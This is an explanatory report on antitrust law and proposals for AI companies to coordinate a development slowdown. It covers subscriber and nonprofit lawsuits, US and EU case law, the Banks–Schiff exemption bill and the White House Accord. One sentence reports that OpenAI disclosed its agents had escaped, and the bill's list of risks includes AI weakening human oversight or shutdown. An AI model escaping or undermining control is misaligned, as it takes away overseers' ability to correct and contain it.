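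Lifland's deepest disagreement with Amodei is over how much time safety requires. Amodei believes the right choices can make the risks of AI "very small", and he considers a complete pause infeasible and undesirable. Lifland thinks making them that small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than America's lead over China, and would therefore probably require an international agreement. He wants AI research and development to pause as soon as possible, partly to show China that the US is serious about negotiating such an agreement. If China still seemed determined to race, he would want development to resume, but as slowly as possible without losing to China.

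## The lawsuit over an alleged slowdown agreement, and the antitrust law behind it

On 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei published his first essay on pacing, four people who pay for AI chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, the AI business of Elon Musk's SpaceX, in a federal court in California. The plaintiffs in *Buist v. Anthropic* allege that the four companies broke US antitrust law by agreeing to slow down, and they want to represent paying subscribers to Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok nationwide. Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'* describes the plaintiffs as AI users in Florida and California.

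### What the subscribers allege

The plaintiffs say the companies reached most of their agreement on 12 September, when Altman, Musk and Hassabis publicly endorsed Amodei's essay. They trace its beginnings to the employees' petition in July (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). They have no leaked emails or secret witnesses. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) quotes their claim that the agreement was "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public".

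Amodei wrote that the government would need to issue a narrow antitrust waiver for certain safety conversations. Two days later Altman said OpenAI did not need to wait for one. The next day, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that joint work with Anthropic and Google DeepMind had begun several weeks earlier, according to Stan. The plaintiffs argue that Amodei's request shows the companies knew they were taking a legal risk, and that going ahead shows intent. This argument discourages openness, since companies that had never mentioned antitrust law would have left less evidence against themselves. It is also in tension with the plaintiffs' statement that they don't mind companies asking for an exemption.

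The plaintiffs claim that subscribers get less for their money if the models improve more slowly than they would have under competition. They want triple damages and a court order against the alleged agreement.

The plaintiffs object that the companies took a "shortcut" by replacing individual responsibility with collective restraint. They do not object to a company slowing down by itself, so by their own reasoning OpenAI's decision to scrap GPT-6.1 Astra would be lawful as long as OpenAI made it alone.

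No ruling had been reported by early December 2026, so all of these claims remain allegations. If the companies ask the judge to dismiss the case, the judge will have to decide whether the alleged facts, if true, plausibly amount to an illegal agreement.

### Two ways to judge an agreement between competitors

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute, prohibits every "contract, combination ..., or conspiracy, in restraint of trade". Almost every contract restrains somebody's trade, so courts apply the ban only to unreasonable restraints. A plaintiff has to show that separate companies made an agreement and that it restrained competition unreasonably.

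Courts judge most agreements under the rule of reason, weighing their benefits to competition against their harms. The plaintiff must first show that the agreement harms competition, for instance by raising prices or lowering quality. The companies then have to show that it also helps competition. If they succeed, the plaintiff can still win by showing that they could have achieved the same benefit while restricting competition less. These cases require economists and internal documents, and often take years.

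A few kinds of agreement are per se illegal, meaning courts condemn them without considering their reasons or effects. They include agreements to fix prices, divide up customers or restrict output (make, develop or sell less). Restricting output is on the list because it raises prices as surely as price-fixing does. If three bakeries together sell 100 loaves a day at $2 each, they take in $200. If they agree to bake only 80 and the shortage raises the price to $3, they take in $240 for less work, and some people go without bread.

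The usual authority is *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984), a case about limits on how many college football games could appear on television. The Supreme Court said that courts ordinarily condemn price-fixing and output limits outright because these practices are very likely to harm competition. It made an exception in this case because sports teams cannot offer a contest unless they agree on some rules. The NCAA still lost under the rule of reason.

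Felstead suggests that courts may also avoid the per se rule when they have little experience with a type of arrangement. He cites the football case, but the Court said there that its decision did not rest on inexperience. *Broadcast Music v. CBS* (1979) is better support. Thousands of composers sold the rights to their music through a single licence at a single price. This was literally price-fixing, but the Court applied the rule of reason because the licence was a new product that no composer could have offered alone.

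It is harder to say whether a slower rate of improvement counts as lower output, since AI companies that slow their development could still sell as many subscriptions as customers want. But the government has treated agreements to hold back technology as antitrust violations before. In 1969 the Justice Department accused the big American carmakers of conspiring to delay pollution-control equipment for cars. The carmakers settled that year, so the case produced no ruling on whether such a conspiracy is per se illegal.

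### Why safety is a weak defence

In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' society defended a rule that stopped its members from bidding against each other on price, arguing that cheap engineering would endanger the public. The Supreme Court called this argument "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". It reasoned that Congress had decided that competition produces better results, and judges could not overrule that decision just because an industry thought competition was too dangerous.

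Even if AI companies avoid the per se rule, a court could believe that a pause would save lives and still give that no weight, because under the rule of reason a benefit counts only if it improves competition. In *NCAA v. Alston* (2021), the Supreme Court told the NCAA that if it wanted an exemption for its social aims, it should ask Congress.

Felstead sees some merit in the argument that frontier AI is different because the possible harm is catastrophic and would fall mostly on people who are not customers. But the difference may be smaller than it looks, since a collapsing bridge can also kill people who are not the engineer's customers, and the Court knew that when it ruled against the engineers. AI companies would have to persuade judges that the scale of the danger calls for a different principle.

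They might do better to present safety as something customers want. If hospitals won't buy AI models until someone has tested them properly, a common test could benefit competition by enlarging the market and giving companies a new way to compete. It is much harder to argue that customers benefit as customers when companies hold back a model those customers would have liked to buy.

### When public statements become an agreement

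Companies can break the Sherman Act without signing anything. In *Interstate Circuit v. United States* (1939), the manager of a chain of cinemas in Texas sent eight film distributors the same letter, which named all eight as recipients and demanded that they impose minimum ticket prices on rival cinemas. The distributors largely complied, and the Supreme Court upheld a finding of conspiracy although nobody proved that they had discussed the demand with each other. Each knew that the others had received the same proposal and that the plan would work only if they all took part.

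The subscribers can make a similar argument. Amodei proposed a common plan in public, his rivals knew that everyone had seen it, and three of them replied favourably within a day. Courts also find an agreement more plausible if each company's conduct would have been against its own interest unless the others did the same.

The legal question depends on whether the companies are in a prisoner's dilemma or an assurance game. In a prisoner's dilemma, slowing down alone always leaves a company worse off, so if several slowed down at once, a judge would have reason to suspect a deal. In an assurance game, each company would slow down once it was confident that its rivals would, and it could gain that confidence by watching them, without a deal. The July petition therefore helps the plaintiffs, because it described intense competitive pressure against slowing down alone, while David Sacks's claim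 that safety is good business would help the companies.

Parallel conduct alone does not establish an illegal agreement. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), customers sued regional telephone companies that had all stayed out of each other's territories. The Supreme Court dismissed the case because each company could have had its own reasons for staying out, and the customers had not alleged enough facts to make an agreement plausible. Competitors may legally watch and respond to each other, as petrol stations on the same street do. If OpenAI paused after an accident and Google then paused out of concern about the same accident, neither would have broken the law.

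The best argument for the companies is that the public statements contained no agreement about speed. Altman promised to admit evaluators, and Musk and Hassabis promised nothing. Nobody named a limit, a date or a penalty, and it is hard to restrict output without specifying by how much. The companies also kept competing, and OpenAI released a new flagship model two months later. OpenAI's training pause came in September and Anthropic's delay in November, and each company gave its own reasons.

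The private talks matter more to the plaintiffs' case than the public praise. *The Buist lawsuit credibly argues* (Hetzscholdt, 2026), a commentary written by ChatGPT, reports that the plaintiffs also allege a working group had existed since July. If its members discussed only how to test models, the case is weak. If they discussed how long to delay training or which capabilities to hold back, the plaintiffs could show a violation without proving that anyone carried out the plan, but to collect damages they would still have to show that it harmed subscribers. The evidence also varies by company. Lehane named Anthropic and Google DeepMind but not SpaceXAI, whose known involvement is little more than Musk's reply, "Dario is right".

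On the public record, the subscribers have shown that the companies talked and that their leaders favoured a slowdown, but not that anyone agreed to one. A judge could reasonably let the case continue so that the subscribers can look for evidence of an agreement in the companies' internal messages. That possibility alone gives companies a reason to be careful about what they say to each other.

### Lobbying together

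Antitrust law allows competitors to ask the government for a law that restricts competition, even if they would profit from it. The Supreme Court established this in *Eastern Railroad Presidents Conference v. Noerr Motor Freight* (1961), in which railways had campaigned for laws that would hurt trucking companies. Employees and companies can therefore jointly petition the federal government for a mandatory slowdown. The signers of the July petition asked the government to support work on pacing, so signing it should not count as an antitrust violation, though a judge may still admit the petition as evidence of what the companies intended.

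The protection covers asking for a law, but not acting as if it already existed. In 1983, lawyers in Washington who defended poor clients jointly refused new cases until the city raised their fees. They won the change in the law they wanted, but in *FTC v. Superior Court Trial Lawyers Association* (1990) the Supreme Court held that their boycott was per se illegal. By the same reasoning, AI companies could campaign together for a law on pacing, but could not jointly stop training to pressure Congress to pass it.

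The protection also does not extend to lobbying a private standards body, at least when the people who vote on its standards have a commercial interest in the result. In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), makers of steel pipes for electrical wiring packed a meeting with new members to keep plastic pipes out of an influential safety code. The Supreme Court refused to protect the scheme, even though lawmakers routinely adopted the code. The standards body that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are planning would also risk antitrust liability if, for example, it wrote tests that only closed models could pass.

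### What a company risks

A private plaintiff who wins can collect three times the harm. Suppose a slowdown lasts three months and makes subscriptions worth 5% less to 40 million people who pay $20 a month. They pay $2.4 billion over those months, so the harm is $120 million and the damages are $360 million. If the slowdown lasts a year and the subscriptions lose 20% of their value, the damages rise to $5.76 billion. Businesses that buy access to the models could also sue. Any one of the companies can be liable for the whole amount, and it cannot make the others contribute.

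State attorneys general can sue on behalf of their residents under federal law or enforce their own states' antitrust laws. As Felstead points out, they do not have to follow the federal government's decisions about which cases to bring. A friendly administration in Washington therefore gives companies only limited protection. The Justice Department can also prosecute the worst violations as crimes, and executives can go to prison.

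A company with Anthropic's revenue could afford the damages in the three-month example. But antitrust law can undo a pausing agreement even if nobody brings an antitrust suit, because courts won't enforce a promise if doing so would bring about the conduct that the law forbids. In the earlier example of three companies and a failed biological-weapons test, a contract with damages of $2 billion could deter company B from carrying on during a pause. If the contract is illegal, A and C cannot collect the money, and B is again better off cheating.

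Prosecutors also try to turn members of a cartel against each other. The Justice Department offers immunity from criminal prosecution to the first company that reports the cartel, so each member has to worry that another will confess first. The government deliberately puts the companies in a prisoner's dilemma. The policy protects customers from price-fixing, but the same pressure would act on companies that had agreed to pause for good reasons.

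### Kinds of cooperation ranked by legal risk

Felstead's work from 2025 and 2026 supports the ranking below, although he does not use these labels himself.

| Arrangement | Legal risk | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| A pause that the law requires | None | Companies are obeying the law |
| One company slows down alone | Very low | There is no agreement |
| Sharing safety information and testing each other's models | Low | It rarely harms competition, unless companies reveal business plans |
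| Common safety standards | Low to moderate | Courts usually apply the rule of reason, but standards can shut out rivals |
| A shared auditor who can trigger pauses | High | One company's failed test stops another's work |
| A formal pausing agreement | Highest | Competitors directly promise to hold back products |

Sharing safety information carries more antitrust risk when it reveals prices, customers or release dates to a rival, because companies can use such details to coordinate without making a deal. Sharing a list of jailbreaks is fairly safe. Giving a competitor access to an unreleased model is riskier because, as Felstead notes, the competitor might infer commercially sensitive information from it. Unfortunately, tests are most useful before a model is released.

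Federal law gives common standards some protection by requiring courts to judge the organisations that develop them under the rule of reason. This protection does not extend to the companies that take part in those organisations. A standard for testing models is easier to defend than one that limits how quickly they may improve.

Felstead thinks a shared auditor is easier to defend if it is independent and its tests leave no room for discretion. But the auditor's separate contracts with developers work only if all the competitors sign similar ones, and a court could treat them as a single agreement with the auditor in the middle.

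OpenAI once promised to stop competing with a safety-conscious rival and start assisting it, and the offer to assist increases the antitrust risk. If OpenAI simply stopped competing, Felstead argues, it would be acting alone. But the rival would presumably have to consent to the help, and the two companies would then have an agreement that took a competitor off the market.

Some plans that sound protective would carry as much legal risk as a formal pause, or more. In Felstead's example, two developers agree not to sell their safest models below a certain price, so that both can afford more safety research. That is price-fixing, and the good cause would not excuse it. Developers also could not ease the pressure of the race by splitting the market, with one taking business customers and another taking consumers.

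The forms of cooperation that carry the least antitrust risk also do the least to slow developers down. According to Felstead, the features that would make a pause work (firm commitments, a duty to notify rivals, verification and penalties for cheating) would also prove an agreement in court. Of Amodei's proposals, agreed limits on the rate of progress carry a great deal of risk, while embedded evaluators carry little if each company admits them separately and the evaluators keep its plans confidential.

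### Could a court allow a formal pause?

A company defending a formal pause would first have to persuade the court not to apply the per se rule. It could argue that, unlike a cartel's output restriction, the pause starts only when a model fails a safety test, ends when the fault is fixed and leaves companies free to compete on price throughout. It could also cite the composers' case to argue that the companies were jointly creating something none of them could offer alone, an assurance that no leading developer would release a model with a known dangerous flaw. An independent auditor and open membership would help, because cartels rarely allow either.

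The opposing lawyers would answer that the companies control most of the market for the best models, that they agreed to delay products customers wanted, and that the Supreme Court rejected their safety argument in 1978. They would also have a good argument under the last step of the rule of reason, which asks whether a less restrictive approach would work. OpenAI cancelled Astra without an agreement, so they could argue that it didn't need one for the next model. The companies could respond that a single cancellation does nothing about rivals' models, but they would then be arguing again that competition itself is the danger, as the engineers did in the 1978 case.

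The opposing lawyers have the stronger case under current law. A narrow pause with an outside auditor might survive a challenge, but company lawyers have to advise on the risk before a court has ruled. Felstead thinks the risk of years in court will deter companies even from cooperation that judges would eventually approve. He also notes that most safety collaboration, such as testing each other's models, would probably survive a challenge, and that antitrust agencies don't open an investigation every time competitors talk. Antitrust law is therefore a weak reason for companies to withhold test results, though it is a credible reason not to sign a pause.

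### Europe bans more and forgives more

American developers also have to obey European competition law if an agreement affects customers in the EU. In *AI & Antitrust* (2021), Hua and Belfield examined how that law might apply to cooperation between AI developers and looked for ways to reconcile the two. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union broadly bans agreements that restrict competition, but lists conditions under which an agreement can be exempt.

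The EU ban is in some ways stricter than the American one. It names agreements that limit "technical development", so lawyers would have little need to argue over whether slower progress counts as lower output. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. Daimler paid nothing because it had reported the others. An agreement between AI companies to slow down would hold back a risk rather than a safety benefit, but like the carmakers' agreement, it would limit how far a technology advances.

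The ban also covers "concerted practices", in which companies knowingly cooperate without reaching an agreement. Public statements can raise this concern. In 2016, fourteen container shipping companies changed how they announced future price increases after the Commission worried that the announcements let them signal their intentions to each other. The heads of AI companies could face similar questions when they discuss in public how much they would slow down if others did the same.

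An agreement can nevertheless be lawful if it meets four conditions:

- it improves production or distribution, or promotes technical or economic progress
- consumers receive a fair share of the benefit
- every restriction in it is indispensable to that benefit
- it leaves substantial competition in the market

The Commission has counted wider benefits under these conditions. In 1999 it approved an agreement among washing-machine makers to stop producing and importing their least efficient models. The agreement reduced choice and raised some prices, but buyers would save on electricity. The Commission also estimated that the environmental benefits to society were more than seven times the extra cost of the machines. American courts have no clear equivalent to this reasoning.

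Under the Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors, however, collective benefits such as cleaner air can offset harm to customers only if those customers substantially overlap with the people who benefit. AI may meet this condition more easily than most industries, because a global catastrophe would hurt subscribers along with everyone else. Suppose a pause delays improvements worth $15 to each subscriber but reduces their chance of dying in an AI disaster by 1 in 100,000. If we value a life at $10 million, as governments often do in similar calculations, the reduction is worth $100 to each subscriber, so they would gain more than they lose even if we ignored the benefit to everyone else.

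Companies that want the exception must prove that the benefits are real, which is difficult because nobody can measure a reduction of 1 in 100,000 in the risk of an unprecedented event. The washing-machine makers could use electricity meters to show savings. AI companies would also have to show that they needed an agreement, and the Commission might reply that each could test its own models or that the EU could pass a law. A pause after a specific failed test would be easier to justify than a general slowdown, because the companies could at least identify the danger.

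Joint safety research has a better chance. An EU regulation quoted by Felstead presumes that research partnerships are most likely to bring progress when the partners contribute "complementary skills, assets or activities". Two developers that pooled different testing methods would fit that description quite well. A pause involves no such contribution, since each company only agrees to stop.

### A lawsuit that asks for the opposite

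On 12 November 2026, four nonprofit groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business in a state court in San Francisco. The groups, which include the consumer advocacy organisation Public Citizen and the Alliance for Secure AI, accuse the companies of going too fast. *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (Swenson, 2026) reports that they want a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new AI models.

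The plaintiffs rely on California's Unfair Competition Law, which people can use to seek court orders against unlawful or unfair business practices in general, not only those that harm competition. The practices they want the court to declare unlawful include recursive self-improvement and the development of AGI or superintelligence, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026). When that article appeared, the day after the filing, no court had ruled on the claims and no company had filed a response.

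Both sets of plaintiffs quote the companies' executives. The subscribers cite the executives' support for a slowdown as evidence of a conspiracy, and the nonprofits cite their warnings of catastrophe as evidence that the companies know their products are unsafe. Defending both cases at once is awkward, because the companies will want to show the subscribers' court that they are competing as hard as ever and the nonprofits' court that they are being careful. They can argue both, but the plaintiffs in each case can quote what the companies say in the other.

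If the nonprofits won, a judge could order all the defendants to stop, which the companies cannot safely agree to do among themselves. Obeying the order would not be a conspiracy, and each company would know that the others were bound by it too. The order would therefore provide both the penalty for defecting that a prisoner's dilemma requires and the confidence in others' cooperation that an assurance game requires. A settlement would be less secure, because five competitors that jointly agreed to slow down to end the case could face another antitrust suit.

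The nonprofits seem unlikely to win, though. A single state judge would have to rule that developing a whole class of technology is unlawful, without a statute that says so, and then define which models the order covered. Judges are usually reluctant to make decisions that large when a legislature could. The order would also leave out Chinese developers and any American company that the nonprofits had not sued.

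## Requests for antitrust protection and the White House Accord

Companies that want to slow down together could avoid most of the legal risk if the government gave them permission first. In 2026 several AI companies asked for that permission, and members of Congress from both parties wrote a bill that would grant it. The Trump administration was hostile to the companies' request and instead brokered its own agreement with them, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence.

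### A waiver for talking or for slowing down

In his September essay, Amodei asked for a narrow antitrust waiver for certain safety conversations. Altman replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for one. Both could be right, because rivals can already discuss how to test their models with little antitrust risk, but the agreed limits on progress in Amodei's second step would require talks that carry a lot of risk.

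A waiver would also give companies only partial protection. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can promise not to sue, but they can't stop anyone else from suing. Only a statute can block private lawsuits, so the subscribers in *Buist v. Anthropic* could have filed their case even if both agencies had approved the talks in writing.

By October the request had grown. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reported that AI companies had approached both Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown.

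### What the Banks–Schiff bill would allow

A bill that went much further than Amodei's waiver was already before Congress. Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, introduced the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026) on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped. Under the bill, two or more companies would not violate antitrust law by doing either of these things:

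- exchanging information or assistance about a covered security risk, in good faith and only for security purposes
- agreeing to reduce such a risk by "delaying or otherwise limiting the release, deployment, use, development, training, testing, or evaluation" of AI

The second item would permit a formal pause, the riskiest arrangement under current law. The sponsors' press release, *Sens. Schiff and Banks, Reps. Latta and Whitesides Introduce Bipartisan Bill* (2026), issued by Schiff's office, focuses on Chinese companies that copy American models. The only delays it mentions are to the deployment of high-risk models, although the bill also covers training and development.

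It lists six kinds of risk, which are that an AI system could:

- fall into the hands of China, Russia, North Korea or Iran, or be copied, developed or used by them, in a way that seriously threatens national security
- substantially help someone to make or use a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon
- disrupt critical infrastructure
- substantially reduce people's ability to oversee, control or shut it down
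- improve itself, or help other AI to improve, in a way that creates a substantial risk of any of the above
- be open to unauthorised access that creates such a risk or benefits one of the four countries

These cover most of the dangers that Amodei and the July petition described. They leave out job losses, harm to users' mental health and the wish to give the public time to deliberate, so companies could not pause together for those reasons.

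In the earlier example, companies A, B and C have similar models that would all fail a biological-weapons test. Under the bill, they would write to the head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, naming the danger and describing what they planned to stop. They could begin the pause as soon as they had sent the letter, because the bill requires notice but not approval. It sets no maximum length for a pause and does not require an independent evaluator. The department would have to keep the notice secret, so the public might never learn of the pause from the government.

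If a subscriber sued, the companies would have to prove that they had acted in good faith and for the "exclusive purpose" of reducing the risk. They would need to show only that this was more likely than not, and the bill allows an "insubstantial" amount of other motives. But businesses rarely act for a single reason. If C had welcomed the pause because its new chips were late, it could lose the exemption over an email saying so. A plaintiff could also use Amodei's remark that coordination could give developers time "without sacrificing commercial advantage".

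A general slowdown would be harder to fit under the bill than a pause after a failed test, because the notice must describe a specific risk and the scope of the restriction. A notice of a pause that cites the risk of biological weapons and lasts until new safeguards pass a specified test would probably be enough. An agreement to improve models at half speed until alignment research catches up might not qualify, although the companies could cite the danger of losing control of their systems.

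The exemption's main benefit might be to make a pausing contract enforceable. Damages of $360 million, as in the earlier three-month slowdown example, would not deter companies from pausing together if each gains $3.5 billion by doing so instead of racing. But without the exemption, A and C could not collect the $2 billion that B had agreed to pay if it broke the contract. The bill only permits a pause, so the companies would still have to write that contract themselves.

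### The defence bill and the argument about China

Bob Latta, a Republican sponsor of the bill in the House, had proposed a similar exemption a month earlier. His *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026) would have added it to a larger House bill, apparently that year's defence bill. Gold's *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (2026) reports that senators had secured a narrow exemption in the annual defence legislation earlier in the year. Congress has to pass that legislation every year, so it is a good place to attach a proposal that might not get a vote by itself.

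Latta's June version gave the government more power over the companies. They would have had to notify the FTC as well as the Justice Department, and would have lost their immunity if either agency determined that they were acting in bad faith or "unreasonably engaging in anticompetitive acts". Under the July bill, the government would have to go to court. It could stop even a good-faith pause by showing that the pause would probably increase the covered risks overall, but the companies would still be protected from damages if they had proved their good faith.

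This last provision could matter a great deal, because one of the covered risks is that a hostile country develops threatening AI. President Trump rejected pacing on the grounds that it would help China. His Justice Department could ask a judge to end a pause for the same reason, and would have a decent chance of succeeding if the pause were long enough for Chinese developers to take the lead.

Supporters of the bill argue that cooperation would help America stay ahead. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, whose writers advised the bill's sponsors, cites testimony from Chris Meserole, who runs the Frontier Model Forum. He said American models had once been 12 to 18 months ahead of foreign ones, and that copying had helped cut that lead to four to six months. He also said antitrust worries had made the Forum's members cautious about discussing even how to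 detect copying, and that they had not discussed how to counter it at all.

A company can make a powerful model harder to copy by releasing it only to trusted partners at first, as Anthropic did with Mythos. But a Chinese developer that can't reach Anthropic's model can copy a similar one from OpenAI or Google, so the restriction works only if all the leading companies adopt it. An agreement among them to adopt it would look like an output restriction. The companies would be holding back to preserve a lead over China, which may explain why the bill attracted sponsors who would never support a general pause.

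Its endorsers are also an unusual mixture, including Google (the only frontier developer on the sponsors' list), the Future of Life Institute and the America First Policy Institute. The Alliance for Secure AI endorsed the bill too, and four months later joined the lawsuit in which plaintiffs are asking a California judge to freeze new models. The two positions are consistent, since a group that wants companies to stop would want them to be free to agree to stop.

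The Senate sent the bill, S. 5105, to its Judiciary Committee, according to PolicySoup's *S. 5105 (119th)*. No such exemption appears to have become law by early December.

### "Moat-digging"

The administration described the companies' request in October as "moat-digging", Law360 reported. In business, a moat is anything that protects a company from competitors. Hanley and Rao (2026), who are also critical of the administration, called the request "a ruse" in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* and proposed their own way to structure safety talks until there is better leadership in Washington.

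Whether an antitrust exemption would entrench the leading AI companies depends on how they used it. If OpenAI, Anthropic and Google stopped training for three months, developers outside the agreement would benefit, because they would have time to catch up. Joint limits on access are more worrying. If the three companies agreed to offer their best models only to 50 trusted partners for the first six months, a start-up that wasn't on the list would have to build its product on an older model while its rivals used the new one. It couldn't turn to another supplier, because all three would have the same rule. The partners would probably be large, established companies, as many of Glasswing's were.

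The Banks–Schiff bill states that its protection for sharing information does not permit price-fixing, dividing up markets or boycotts, but it does not repeat this for agreements to delay or limit AI. This omission may have a practical reason, since a court could call almost any joint refusal to release a model a boycott. Companies would still have to prove that security was their exclusive purpose. Congress could also require companies to choose trusted partners by published criteria, which would protect start-ups without preventing a pause.

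### What antitrust specialists prefer

In November the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby group, asked its panel of antitrust specialists what the law should do if competing AI companies agree that safety requires a slower rollout. Most of those quoted in the Chamber's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but thought guidance from the antitrust agencies would help. The answers are anonymous and the Chamber gave no count, so they indicate only a general tendency, though the panel includes former senior officials from both agencies.

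The panellists objected to an exemption mainly because of past experience. One pointed to a long history of industries that set anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another thought a statute written for AI would soon be out of date, whereas agencies can easily amend or withdraw guidance. A third wrote "But please, no exemption", while wishing for more confidence in the present agencies. At least one was open to an exemption, and feared that companies would otherwise gradually erode the rules.

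These are good reasons to be wary, but the panel's preferred remedy would do little for a joint pause, because guidance can only explain existing law. The panellist who worried about an outdated statute also said that the Supreme Court's 1978 ruling against the engineers arguably prevents agencies from weighing safety against competition. If so, guidance could reassure companies that want to test each other's models, but an official would have a weak legal basis for approving a pause. Another panellist, who opposed an exemption, thought that the government should regulate AI in advance and that the major developers had already shown they lacked the right incentives.

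### Comparing the tools

The table compares the Banks–Schiff bill with the other ways to protect cooperation, including several that Congress has already created for other purposes.

| Tool | What it protects companies from | Who supervises | Could it cover a joint pause? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agency guidelines | Federal lawsuits, in practice | The agencies, if they investigate | Probably not |
| Business review letter | A Justice Department lawsuit over a specific plan | The Justice Department, in advance | Only if the department considers it lawful |
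| Research joint-venture act (1984) | Automatic condemnation and triple damages | The courts | No |
| Cybersecurity sharing act (2015) | Antitrust claims over shared threat information | The courts | No |
| Defense Production Act agreement | Antitrust claims over approved conduct | Federal officials, throughout | Possibly, but nobody has tried |
| Banks–Schiff bill | Antitrust claims, including private ones | The Justice Department receives notice, and courts judge later | Yes, for a covered risk |
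| A law that requires the pause | Antitrust claims over obeying it | A regulator | Yes |

**Guidelines.** The Justice Department and the FTC published guidelines on collaboration between competitors in 2000 and withdrew them in December 2024. Their "safety zones" described arrangements the agencies would not normally challenge. Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, suggests restoring the guidelines with a safety zone for AI safety research. He is somewhat hopeful because Andrew Ferguson, who now chairs the FTC, voted against the withdrawal. The agencies have since begun writing a replacement. When the Chamber's *The Prompt* (2026) asked specialists what it should contain, several wanted safety zones back, and one said that clear rules to cite are helpful when advising clients.

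A company can describe a plan to the Justice Department and request a **business review letter** stating whether the department would challenge it. The letter is more precise than a guideline, but according to Just Security it often takes months. Three companies that had just discovered a dangerous capability could finish their pause before the letter arrived. Companies would do better to submit a plan now, including what would trigger a pause and the rules for ending it, and get an answer before any model fails. Even a favourable letter would not bind subscribers or state attorneys general.

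**The research joint-venture act.** Congress passed the National Cooperative Research Act in 1984, when American companies complained that fear of lawsuits was holding back joint research, and later extended it to joint production. Courts must judge qualifying ventures under the rule of reason, and companies that notify the government risk having to pay only for the actual harm rather than triple that amount. In the earlier example, that would cut the damages from $360 million to $120 million. Two developers that built a shared set of safety tests could probably qualify, but an agreement to pause development could not, because the act excludes agreements that restrict output. Felstead proposes amending the act to allow restrictions that demonstrably reduce risk, under a process that is transparent, time-limited and open to review. His version would be easier to police than the Banks–Schiff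 bill, which has no time limit and keeps notices secret.

In April 2014 the two agencies said that antitrust law should not get in the way of companies sharing information about cyberattacks. Companies remained nervous, and 20 months later Congress passed the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act, which exempted such sharing from antitrust law. According to Just Security, the act may not have changed much about what was legal, but it gave companies certainty. The Banks–Schiff bill copies the act's key sentence and its definition of antitrust law, which includes state law. The precedent supports the first half of the bill much better than the second, because the 2015 act let companies warn each other about hackers, which deprived nobody of a product.

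It also shows that an exemption can be hard to renew. According to ArcaMax, a long-term renewal of the act was stuck in Congress in June 2026, partly because some members objected to the government's cybersecurity agency. Companies would hesitate to enter a multi-year pacing agreement if its legal protection might lapse halfway through.

The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the government sponsor voluntary agreements among competitors when they are needed for national defence. Officials approve the agreement, attend the companies' meetings and keep a record of them. The attorney general must first find that nothing less harmful to competition would achieve the purpose. Companies then have a defence against antitrust claims if they can show that they kept to the agreement's terms. In 2020 the Federal Emergency Management Agency used this power to let medical suppliers coordinate during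 the pandemic.

For AI, such an agreement would have two advantages over the Banks–Schiff bill. Officials would supervise the companies throughout, which answers part of the "moat-digging" complaint, and Congress would not have to pass a new law. But governments have used the power to increase supplies of goods such as masks and oil, and a court might doubt that it extends to limiting production. The agreement would also need the administration's support, and the current administration has treated pacing as a conspiracy.

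### When the government imposes the delay

A legal requirement avoids the antitrust problem because the companies don't have to agree on anything with each other. The government has already acted quickly in two cases, and neither company needed an antitrust exemption or had to trust a rival. According to Just Security, the administration was so concerned about the capabilities of Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models that it put export controls on them for 18 days. OpenAI first released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request.

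Those decisions applied to individual companies, however, and a company that is singled out falls behind its rivals. A general rule is fairer. A 2026 executive order asked all frontier developers to give the government 30 days to review a new model before its release. But the review is voluntary, so a company that would willingly give officials 90 days may offer only 30 if it expects its rivals to do the same. It can't ask them to jointly promise 90 days without antitrust risk. A mandatory 90-day review would give officials that time without putting any company at a disadvantage to rivals subject to the same law.

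Amodei had asked for part of this in June. He wanted the executive order to go further and require tests for cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). Two bills from July move in that direction. Tech Policy Press' *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026) describes one from Senator Mark Warner that would create a framework for testing frontier models before deployment. The other, the AI Kill Switch Act, would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the technical ability to slow, suspend or shut down those systems.

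Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, who introduced the Kill Switch Act, also cosponsor the antitrust bill in the House. If both passed, companies would be able to suspend their systems and allowed to agree on when. Neither bill would require them to suspend their systems, so companies in a prisoner's dilemma would still need a contract with penalties.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September, two weeks after calling the case for pacing a "sick conspiracy", Trump hosted the heads of the leading AI companies and published an agreement with them, the White House Accord. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) lists six signatories: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia. Trump prefers to call AI in general "super intelligence", so the Accord is not specifically about systems that surpass humans.

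Musk's company signed the Accord but has never joined the Frontier Model Forum. Microsoft and Amazon belong to the Forum but did not sign the Accord. No Chinese developer takes part in either.

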